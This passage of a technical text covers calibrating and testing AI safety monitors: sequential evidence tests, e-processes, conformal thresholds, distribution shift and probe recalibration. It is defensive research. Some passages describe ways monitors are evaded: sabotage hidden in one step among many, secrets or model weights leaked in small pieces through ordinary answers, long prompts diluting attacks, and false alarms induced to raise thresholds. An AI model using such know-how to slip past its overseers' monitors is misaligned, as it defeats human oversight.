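Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, combines the evidence from all the steps. Write *f*₀(*x*) for the probability of an observation *x* on a benign step and *f*₁(*x*) for its probability on a harmful one. After *n* independent steps, the evidence for harm is

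*L*ₙ = [*f*₁(*x*₁)/*f*₀(*x*₁)] × … × [*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)].

The test rejects the null hypothesis when *L*ₙ reaches an upper threshold, accepts it when *L*ₙ falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. Thresholds of 1/α and β keep the false-positive rate at or below α and the miss rate at or below β.

In the example, each sign multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each step without a sign multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. At a 5% level, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20. Three signs in a row are enough, since they raise the evidence to 4, 16 and then 64. If the first four steps are a sign, no sign, a sign and a sign, the evidence goes to 4, 2.7, 10.7 and then 42.7, and the alarm goes off at step 4.

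On a harmful step, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(2/3), or 0.311, on average. At that rate, harmful behaviour would take about 9.6 steps to reach the threshold of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0. The true average is closer to 12 steps, because the evidence usually jumps well past 20 when it crosses.

Ramdas and Wang compare Wald's test with the best fixed-length test on a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time. With both error rates limited to 5%, the fixed-length test needs 280 tosses, while Wald's test needs on average about 138 if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, which neither hypothesis describes, Wald's test takes 235 tosses on average, and both tests detect the bias only about half the time. A monitor designed for blatant misbehaviour will similarly be slow to detect a milder form, and will often miss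 it.

A safety monitor usually doesn't need the lower threshold. Accepting the null hypothesis would end the monitoring, but an agent that has behaved well for 50 steps may still misbehave on the next.

### Why an alarm at 1/α limits false alarms

The guarantee can be explained in terms of gambling, a framing that *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) uses throughout. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on harm at every step, at odds that are fair if the task is benign. A sign multiplies the money by 4, and its absence multiplies it by 2/3. On a benign step, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the gambler expects neither profit nor loss.

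The gambler's money is an example of a test martingale. This is a quantity *M*ₜ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and satisfies, under the null hypothesis,

E[*M*ₜ | the first *t* − 1 steps] = *M*ₜ₋₁.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often a test martingale can grow large:

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at some time *t*) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. A gambler who can't borrow can't expect to profit from fair bets under any stopping rule, so the expected amount at the end is at most 1. If *q* is the chance of ever reaching 20, the expected amount is at least 20*q*, so *q* is at most 1/20. This bound holds for any number of steps, so the monitor can check after every step of a task of any length.

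The limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm applies to each task separately. A service that restarts the evidence at 1 for each new task and sets α at 5% can therefore raise false alarms on 50,000 of a million benign tasks.

For many monitors, the actual false-alarm rate is well below α. In the example, it is about 2.8% at a threshold of 20, again because the evidence overshoots the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives 3.2% as a possible true rate for a 5% test and shows how to compute a threshold below 1/α for a limited number of steps, if the null distribution is known well enough. In the example, lowering the threshold to 16 would raise the false-alarm rate to about 4% and shorten the average time to detect harm from about 12 steps to 10.5.

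Harm that starts late is harder to detect. Over 50 benign steps with the expected five signs, the evidence falls to about 0.00001. If the agent then begins to misbehave, the monitor needs 11 signs in a row, or roughly 46 steps at the usual rate, for the evidence to reach 20. A gambler can avoid this by dividing the initial money into 100 equal parts and starting to bet with a new part at each of 100 steps. Ramdas and colleagues note that averages of test martingales remain valid if the weights are fixed in advance. With the money divided this way, six signs in a row are enough at any point in the task, and harm that starts at step 51 takes roughly 24 steps to detect. However, harm present from the first step takes longer to detect than with a single bet.

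### When benign behaviour varies

Benign tasks differ, so a single benign distribution is rarely realistic. If the warning sign appears on 10% of benign steps in programming tasks but 20% in system administration, the original multipliers are too high for system administration. The expected multiplier there is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2/3, or 1.33, so the evidence grows in expectation even though nothing is wrong. Over an unlimited run, the chance of a false alarm is more than half.

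An e-process solves this. It is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, for every kind of benign behaviour that the null hypothesis includes. Ville's inequality applies to it with the same threshold of 1/α. If the benign sign rate is at most 20%, multiplying the evidence by 2 when the sign appears and by 3/4 when it doesn't gives an e-process. The expected multiplier is exactly 1 at a 20% rate and 0.875 at 10%. However, by the simple calculation, harmful tasks now need about 29 steps to reach the threshold, up from 9.6.

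Errors in estimating harmful behaviour are less serious, because they don't affect the false-alarm guarantee. Ramdas and colleagues show that a tester can estimate the harmful distribution from earlier steps, however badly, and still have a test martingale. However, these errors slow detection. If harmful steps showed the sign 25% of the time rather than the assumed 40%, the original multipliers would take about 70 steps to raise an alarm. Below about 23%, the evidence would tend to shrink and the monitor would miss most of the harm.

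### E-valuator: estimated evidence with a calibrated threshold

A developer seldom knows the distribution of a language model's scores, let alone how the scores in one task depend on one another. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) estimate the evidence from data, then calibrate on its highest value in each task. They monitor question-answering agents to detect wrong final answers, using a "verifier" model that scores the work after every step.

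They use half of the labelled tasks to train a separate logistic regression for each step *t*, which predicts from all the scores so far whether the answer will be wrong. If *g*ₜ is the predicted probability of a wrong answer and π is the overall share of wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives the estimated evidence

*M*ₜ = [*g*ₜ/(1 − *g*ₜ)] × [(1 − π)/π].

The regression uses the whole history, so the method doesn't assume that steps are independent. If the estimates were perfect, this ratio would be a test martingale, and its logarithm would grow faster on average in failing tasks than the logarithm of any other e-process.

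The threshold 1/α loses its exact guarantee when the ratios are estimated, because their expected value on correctly answered tasks may exceed 1. Underestimating how often good work receives a suspicious score has the same effect as using programmers' odds for system administrators. An alarm also depends on the highest of many estimates, which is more likely to be too high. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use the other half of the labelled tasks to set the threshold, applying the high-probability rule to the highest *M*ₜ in each correctly answered task. This guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, although poor estimates reduce detection.

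Nine-tenths of α goes to the false-positive limit, and the remaining tenth covers the chance that the calibration set is misleading. This requires at least 116 correctly answered tasks in the half that sets the threshold at a 5% target, and at least 765 at a 1% target.

E-valuator kept false alarms within the target on all six sets of questions tested, which covered mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Two of the three agents used tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning in steps. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%. The verifier was Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompted to give a probability of success.

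| Rule | Wrong answers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the stated probability of success falls below 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Certified threshold on the raw score | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Estimated evidence with a randomised 1/α rule | 84% | 41% |

The randomised rule uses a threshold of 1/α at every step except the last, where it multiplies that threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. It exceeded the limit by only one percentage point on HotpotQA, but it also exceeded the limit on three of the other question sets.

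E-valuator detected more than twice as many wrong answers as the certified raw threshold, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. The raw threshold left unused 28 of the 40 percentage points of false alarms it was allowed. A fairer comparison would match E-valuator's 31% false-alarm rate by choosing at random, for each task, between the two raw-score thresholds in the table's first two rows. This would detect about 55% of wrong answers. By this estimate, 19 points of the 42-point gap in detection come from the unused allowance, and the other 23 come from something E-valuator does better. An intermediate threshold on the raw score, if one exists, could reduce those 23 points.

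E-valuator also halted tasks that were failing sooner. On HotpotQA it took 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for the certified raw threshold. On MATH, a set of competition problems, many alarms came after the very first step. A reasoning error would seldom be visible that early, so the monitor was probably detecting hard problems. Stopping at such alarms saves computation, but a false alarm can end a task that would have succeeded. In one comparison on MATH, early stopping saved 16% of the tokens but lowered the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%.

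### One threshold on the raw score

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether estimating the ratios is worth the effort. Their monitor compares the raw score at every step with a single certified threshold, set either by conformal risk control or by a high-probability rule. They compared this monitor with two versions of E-valuator, the calibrated one and one that raises an alarm at 1/α.

In the MATH experiments, the monitored models were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. The scores came from a model trained to check each step of a solution. The high-probability threshold on the raw score and the calibrated E-valuator detected similar shares of the wrong solutions. The 1/α version detected the most wrong solutions when the false-positive limit was strict, but on Mistral it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits, a failure that estimated ratios can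 cause.

They also monitored harmful text. The calibrated E-valuator detected the most on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers over several turns. The raw thresholds did best on FineHarm, a collection of single answers. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits on both collections.

The choice of score affected detection more than the choice of test. On FineHarm, the score came from a small model trained to recognise harm in unfinished text, and detection came close to 100%. On the red-teaming conversations, it came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and detection stayed below 80%. These are different data sets, so the score may not explain the whole gap. The comparison between the trained checker and Mistral's confidence in its own words is better evidence of the score's effect, because only the score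 changed. The confidence score was the log-probability of the least likely token in each step, with the sign reversed so that higher means more suspicious. It takes almost no compute, but all four monitors detected far fewer wrong solutions with it than with the trained checker.

Schirmer and colleagues found that the raw thresholds usually raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution on MATH. They measured this delay only on failures that a monitor detected, which can make a more sensitive monitor look slow. Suppose one monitor detects 50 failures, on average halfway through. A second monitor detects the same 50 at the same points, plus 20 more at 90% of the way through. Its average delay is 61%, although it is never later than the first. This may explain some of E-valuator's longer delays, because it detected more failures in some of the tests. Comparing alarm times on failures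 that both monitors detected would show how much of the difference it explains.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used MATH to compare E-valuator with a high-probability threshold on the raw score. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator detected more than the threshold, and earlier, but Schirmer and colleagues found that it detected about as much and raised alarms later. No experiment has varied one factor at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

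The verifiers probably account for much of the difference. Those in the E-valuator study were weak, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.59 and 0.70. Combining several noisy scores like these removes some of the noise. But earlier scores add little when one step's score is nearly enough on its own, as on FineHarm, and estimating a ratio for every step introduces its own errors.

Coarse scores may explain the large gap on HotpotQA. The verifier there was a prompted model that gave only a few distinct scores. As in the email test by Bista and colleagues, a certified threshold on such scores may have to keep the false-positive rate far below the permitted limit. E-valuator turns a history of coarse scores into a much finer scale, so its false-positive rate can get closer to the limit. Coarse scores can't be the whole explanation, because Sadhuka and colleagues still found an advantage for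 E-valuator on MATH, where the verifier's scores were nearly continuous.

Long sequences can favour either E-valuator or a single threshold. A verifier's scores may rise or fall as a task goes on, even when the work is good, and a single threshold then raises most of its false alarms at the stage where benign scores are highest. E-valuator can correct for this because it fits a separate model for each step. But each model needs enough labelled tasks that last that long, and the fewest tasks reach the late steps. A single threshold needs no such models and can use all the benign calibration tasks, while E-valuator uses half of the data for its ratios.

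A developer with a strong score and a few hundred labelled tasks has little reason to start with anything more complex than one certified threshold. If the score is weak or coarse, estimated evidence is worth testing, provided the developer calibrates the threshold for that evidence instead of relying on 1/α.

### Deliberate misbehaviour

Both studies mostly measure wrong answers or harmful text, and an agent that deliberately misbehaves may produce a different pattern of scores. A hard question is hard from the first step, so suspicion can build up over the whole task. Sabotage might be one command in a hundred, and if evidence is accumulated, the 99 harmless steps can outweigh the harmful one. A threshold on the highest score works better there. If the agent copies out a secret in many small pieces, no single step may look suspicious, and accumulation works better. A developer who expects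 both can run both monitors and divide α between them.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an e-process on a deliberate, gradual attack. In their scenario, an attacker controls a server that runs a language model and leaks the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. A trusted computer repeats each request and looks for differences. Small numerical errors also cause differences in 41% to 87% of responses from uncompromised servers, depending on the model, so the monitor counts several kinds of difference, including ones that numerical error seldom causes.

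They avoid estimated ratios. For each kind of difference, they count how many of 125 benign responses contain it and calculate an upper confidence bound *q* on its benign rate. A new response multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the difference occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the monitor chooses the size of the bet, λ, from earlier responses only. If the true benign rate is at most *q*, the expected multiplier is at most 1. The multipliers of 2 and 3/4 in the earlier example have this form, with *q* at 20% and λ at 1.25. The monitor averages the evidence from seven kinds of difference and raises an alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 0.5%, plus another 0.5% for the chance that one of the bounds is too low.

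This caution slows detection. Their formula sets the assumed benign rate as high as 5.6% even for a difference that never occurs in the 125 benign responses. The monitor still detected the simpler of two attacks in every test sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms in 250 responses, while a rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous-looking token flagged nearly every benign sequence. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built the test sequences by resampling recorded responses, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 independent sequences. Against an attacker who knew more about the server, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the leak rate.

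The false-alarm targets in the studies of wrong answers are also far too loose for most safety monitors. Schirmer and colleagues tested limits from 5% to 50%, while a service with a million tasks may need 0.05%. At that limit, an exact e-process raises an alarm when its value reaches 2,000, compared with 20 at a 5% limit. In the warning-sign example, tightening the limit 100-fold makes the simple estimate of the time to detection only two and a half times as long, 24 steps instead of 9.6. A calibrated threshold on the highest score would require at least 1,999 benign tasks, or 5,990 for 95% confidence. The e-process may need fewer benign examples, but its guarantee depends on correct assumptions about how benign steps follow one another. If warning signs tend to cluster in harmless work, multiplying the evidence as though they were independent can easily push the false-alarm rate above 0.05%.

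When actions are irreversible, the monitor still has to check each command before it runs. Accumulated evidence can at most lower the threshold for blocking the next command. A developer who lets the threshold change this way has to calibrate the combined rule on whole benign tasks, because neither the original threshold's guarantee nor Ville's inequality covers it.

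## Keeping the guarantee when the data change

Every guarantee so far depends on new benign cases resembling the calibration cases. This may stop being true when a company opens its service to new users, when people start pasting in longer documents, or when a developer updates the model that a probe reads. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. If a tuned threshold and a certified threshold are set to the same value on the same score, a shift changes both false-positive rates by the same amount. It also weakens the certified threshold's bound, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

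### What remains of the bound

Let *P* be the distribution of benign scores at calibration and *Q* their distribution in use. The total variation distance between the two is

ε = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|,

where the maximum runs over all sets *A* of scores. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The scores above a threshold *t* form one such set, so

*Q*(score > *t*) ≤ *P*(score > *t*) + ε.

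Under the average guarantee, *P*(score > *t*) is at most α on average over calibration sets, so the false-positive rate in use is at most α + ε on average. Bista and colleagues give this bound for their email filter. The bound in a high-probability guarantee also rises from α to α + ε.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound, which also covers calibration cases that drift over time or depend on one another. The paper points out that the distance between two sets of scores can't exceed the distance between the raw inputs, and is often much smaller. In the email data, for example, a simple classifier could tell from the text which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so the raw emails must differ greatly between collections. A filter that ignores those differences can still give them similar scores.

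The bound is nearly useless when the target is low. With a target of 0.1% and a distance of 1%, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the target. A real shift can raise the false-positive rate almost that far. For example, if a new feature brings in an unfamiliar kind of harmless request that makes up 1% of benign traffic, and the monitor flags every one, the rate rises from 0.1% to almost 1.1%. To guarantee no more than twice the target, the developer would have to know that the distance was at most 0.1%, and establishing that is harder than measuring the new false-positive rate directly.

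A limit on how much more common each kind of benign request can become is more useful here. If no kind becomes more than three times as common, and each kind keeps the same distribution of scores, the false-positive rate can at most triple, from 0.1% to 0.3%. This bound on the false-positive rate doesn't hold if new kinds of request appear that were absent when the developer calibrated the monitor.

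### An email filter on another collection

Bista and colleagues tested the effect of shift by calibrating on legitimate emails from one public collection and testing on another. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, their BERT filter calibrated on the Enron collection flagged 2.1% of 801 legitimate emails from the SpamAssassin collection. When they calibrated it on SpamAssassin emails instead, it flagged 1.1%.

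The difference is 17 false alarms against 9. If the calibration emails had the same mix of sources as the test emails, about 1,600 of them came from Enron. With exchangeable data, a calibration set of that size would lead to 17 or more false alarms only about 1% of the time, so distribution shift is the likely cause, although its size is uncertain. The test was also mild, because BERT's training emails came from the same pool of collections. A filter could do worse on emails from a new source.

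The two prompted models had false-positive rates between 0.0% and 1.7% when the calibration and test collections differed. The 1.7% was GPT-4o's rate on Enron emails, compared with 0.1% when it was also calibrated on Enron emails. The rate probably jumped because GPT-4o's score takes only ten values.

### Gemini's probes on very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) reports much larger failures. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because many harmless security questions resemble such requests.

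The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2. However, the validation data held only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the quantity they minimised was in effect

(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

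One percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. This weighting penalizes false alarms heavily but sets no limit on them.

The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. The ordinary prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to it in the validation set. The test set also included conversations with several turns, known jailbreaks, and prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The researchers had trained most of the probes only on much shorter prompts.

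| Monitor | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
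| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The way each probe combines its token scores probably explains these results. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. In a prompt with 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average can dilute one harmful request until it disappears. A MultiMax probe has several sets of learned weights, called heads. It adds up the highest token score from each head, so harmless tokens can't dilute a harmful request. But among 900,000 harmless tokens, some are likely to score high by chance, just as a longer task gives a step-by-step monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

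The selected probe averages over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. A single odd token has less influence than in a MultiMax probe, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. The researchers selected this design after seeing the test results, which may make its results look slightly better than they should. But the gap between 1.23% and 82.14% is far too large for that to explain.

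Training on long prompts also worked, even with the ordinary attention design, but was 22 times as expensive. For changes other than length, the researchers conclude that a good architecture must be combined with varied training data. Their training set included harmless security questions and conversations with several turns. Choosing a better architecture reduced error more than using validation data to pick the best of 100 training runs. The weighted test error in typical runs was 0.064 for the averaged linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, while picking the best run reduced it by 0.008 on average.

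A certified threshold could not have replaced the new architecture and training data, because they made long attacks more likely to score above long benign prompts, and changing a threshold does not change the scores. If the researchers had calibrated the MultiMax probe on short benign prompts, the guarantee would have covered only short prompts. Calibrating it on long prompts would have raised the threshold until the probe flagged few harmless ones, but the probe would then have detected only the attacks that scored above that threshold. The plain attention probe would have passed any false-positive test on long prompts while missing 88% of the attacks. Calibrating the plain probe separately on long prompts could lower its threshold for them, but this would help only if long attacks still scored above most long benign prompts.

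The selected probe still has serious weaknesses. It flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, and it missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

### Groups that the overall rate hides

A monitor can stay within its overall false-positive limit while repeatedly blocking a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues tested their first Constitutional Classifiers for chemical weapons on harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. The same classifiers raised the refusal rate on general traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

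These numbers are compatible. If 1% of traffic were questions like those in GPQA, the classifiers could flag 26% of them and 0.12% of everything else and still have an overall rate of 0.38%. Real chemistry users should be blocked less often than the GPQA figure suggests. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, which is still about nine times the increase on general traffic.

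Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these exam questions at the same level of protection. They conclude that the smaller ones often weren't capable enough in advanced chemistry to classify it accurately.

Developers may not know which groups to check. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to sort conversations into clusters by topic. The tool showed that safety classifiers had flagged harmless clusters of conversations about improving a résumé and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and that they too rarely flagged a cluster of requests for explicit content.

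Once a developer has identified a group, the direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for it. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this requires at least 299 independent benign cases from the group. If the group makes up 0.1% of benign traffic, a random sample would need about 299,000 benign cases to contain that many, so the developer needs a way to search for the group's cases. Some cases, such as a chemistry question in Swahili, belong to several groups. Using the highest of those groups' thresholds keeps the false-positive rate within the limit for each group.

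Detection is the harder problem, because to flag only 1% of graduate chemistry questions instead of 26%, the developer must raise the threshold for the topic in which dangerous requests are most likely. If the classifier can't tell an advanced question from a dangerous one, lowering the false-positive rate to a fair level for chemists will let more dangerous requests through. The developer then needs a better score, which may require training on more examples of harmless chemistry.

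No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, a developer almost never sees the same one twice, so no amount of data can rule out a failure on a particular input.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a weaker requirement for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown value. The error limit α must hold for every group that makes up at least a share *g* of all cases, including groups nobody has named. A monitor can meet this requirement with an overall false-positive rate of α*g*, because even if all the false alarms fell on one group of that size, the group's rate would be at most α*g*/*g*, or α. So protecting every group of 1% or more with a 1% limit requires an overall rate of 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999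 calibration cases and greatly reduces detection. The paper proves that, for prediction intervals, no method without further assumptions can do essentially better than tightening the overall limit in this way. Developers therefore have to choose in advance which groups to protect.

### Weighting the calibration cases

When traffic changes in a known way, a developer can reuse old calibration cases by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method. The weight of a case is the likelihood ratio, which is how common its kind is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. The p-value for a new case with score *s* and weight *w* becomes

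*p* = (*w* + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least *s*) / (*w* + total weight of all calibration cases).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmless calibration cases, of which 10% involve coding, and coding then grows to half of the traffic. If the old threshold flags 5.5% of harmless coding requests and 0.5% of other harmless requests, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. The weighted method gives each coding case a weight of 5 and every other case a weight of 0.56. These weights raise the threshold to about where it would be if half of the calibration cases had involved coding.

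Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a small part of the data now carries much of the weight. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which gives 3,600 here instead of 10,000. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated both the repair and the loss of precision on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Their intervals were meant to miss the true value 10% of the time. An artificial shift raised the miss rate from 9.8% to 17.8%, and weighting reduced it to 9.2%, with more variation between repetitions.

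They knew the correct weights because they created the shift themselves. In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish old traffic from new. Long texts can differ in so many ways that these estimates may be poor. New traffic also contains harmful cases, and a surge of attacks could distort weights that are supposed to describe benign traffic.

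Weighting also assumes that the new data differ only in how common each kind of input is. For a monitor, benign requests of a given kind must keep the same distribution of scores, and every kind in the new traffic must have had some chance of appearing in the old. Weighting can't correct for requests in a programming language that didn't exist at calibration, for example. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes similar weights for when only the mix of classes changes. A monitor calibrated on benign cases alone doesn't need these weights, because an increase in harmful traffic doesn't affect the share of benign cases that set off an alarm.

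A high-probability guarantee is harder to keep after weighting. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case becomes 21 times as common and everything else hardly changes. Older bounds depend on the largest weight, so they are as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. The effective sample size, however, falls by only about 17%. The paper develops sharper guarantees for shifts of this kind.

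If the developer doesn't know how the data have changed, they can give recent cases more weight. Barber and colleagues (2022) suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, and show that the guarantee weakens only slightly if the drift is slow. However, a low false-positive target requires the weights to shrink very slowly. If each case weighs 1% less than the next newer one, the smallest possible p-value is 1%, so a monitor with a 0.1% target would never raise an alarm. To reach 0.1%, the weights can fall by no more than 0.1% per case, so a case keeps at least half its weight until almost 700 newer ones have arrived.

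### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Another approach waits for errors and corrects the threshold afterwards. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working level αₜ, which changes after every case. For a monitor, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if a benign case set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A false alarm lowers the working level, which raises the threshold. Each benign case that passes quietly lowers the threshold slightly.

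The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working level falls below 0, the monitor raises no alarms, so the level has to rise again. If it exceeds 1, the monitor flags everything, so the level has to fall. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the difference between the average error and α, after *T* benign cases, is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*).

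With a 1% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the false-positive rate over 20,000 benign cases lies within about one percentage point of the target. They tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a 10% error target. Its error rate stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while that of a fixed method moved far from it. They show results for four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method failed clearly on them.

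The same step size is too large for a monitor with a low target. At 1%, one false alarm halves the working level to about 0.5%, and a second reduces it almost to 0. A third in quick succession makes it negative, and the monitor then raises no alarms for the next 97 benign cases, even if harmful requests arrive among them. A smaller step prevents such gaps but makes the monitor slow to adapt. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it permits days with many false alarms followed by days with no protection. An attacker who could cause false alarms on purpose could use them to raise the threshold.

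The rule requires someone to decide whether each case was benign. When harm is rare, the developer can treat quiet cases as benign with little error, so reviewers only need to judge the alarms, but they must do so promptly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each verdict arrives τ cases late, the rule behaves like τ separate, interleaved sequences, each updated only from its own errors. The bound becomes τ times as loose. If verdicts arrive 500 cases late, reaching one-point accuracy takes about 10 million benign cases instead of 20,000.

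Review delays also depend on the case, because an ambiguous transcript takes longer to judge than an obvious mistake. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one kind of sequential guarantee still holds with late labels if the delays are independent of the outcomes, but a real review queue may not meet that condition. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies a predictor that can follow up only a limited number of cases at once. The predictor jointly chooses its predictions, which cases to track, and how long to track them. A safety team with a long review queue has to make a similar choice.

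### Recalibrating after an update

The developer causes some shifts and knows exactly when they happen. A new model or prompt produces a new score, so the developer has to restart the calibration procedure.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of skipping this step. They trained linear probes on language models' activations, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced each model with an updated version while keeping the probe and threshold. Across 18 comparisons from 16 public model updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

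The area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have noticed nothing. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more benign cases over the old threshold. With normally distributed scores, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases.

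They also compared ways of detecting the damage without new labels. Estimating the new false-positive rate from stored benign prompts detected 92% of the changes that had doubled or halved the rate, and raised no alarm in 90% of the other cases. A rule based on the area under the curve detected 2% of those changes.

The repair takes little effort. Shire and Kim ran the stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold from the new scores. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. A developer who resets the threshold with the conformal rule, using benign prompts that represent current traffic, also regains the finite-sample guarantee.

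Developers can calibrate a monitor on stored prompts if it reads only what users write. If it reads the model's answers or an agent's actions, they have to run benign tasks with the new model and calibrate on the results, because the stored transcripts show how the old model behaved. This is true even if the monitor itself has not changed.

Each recalibration is another chance for the high-probability guarantee to fail. If a developer recalibrates every month with independent data and 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the twelve thresholds exceeds the false-positive limit can be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident about the whole year, the developer can divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among the months. For a 1% false-positive target, this raises the minimum number of benign cases from 299 a month to 546.

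### Alarms for the shift itself

Users can also change their behaviour without warning, so a developer may want an alarm for shifts in the data as well as for harm. Conformal p-values provide one. If the data are exchangeable and the program breaks ties at random, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are also independent if the program adds each new case to the reference set after ranking it. A conformal test martingale is a running bet that the p-values are *not* evenly spread.

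Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the gambler's money by

1 + *b*(*p* − 0.5),

where *b* is −1, 0 or 1. With *b* at −1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 1.49 and a p-value of 0.99 multiplies it by 0.51. The average multiplier is 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. The program raises an alarm if it does.

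These bets react to changes in the bulk of the scores, which may not be the changes that matter for a monitor. Suppose a monitor with a 0.1% target begins to flag 1% of benign cases, while the other scores stay the same. Reviewers get ten times as many false alarms, but the average p-value moves only from 0.5 to 0.4955, so these bets gain almost nothing. A bet on the highest scores works much better. If a p-value of 0.001 or less multiplies the money by 10, and any other p-value multiplies it by 0.991, the money grows a hundredfold after about 330 cases on average. Both kinds of bet also respond to an increase in harmful requests, so someone has to look at the traffic to find out what caused the change.

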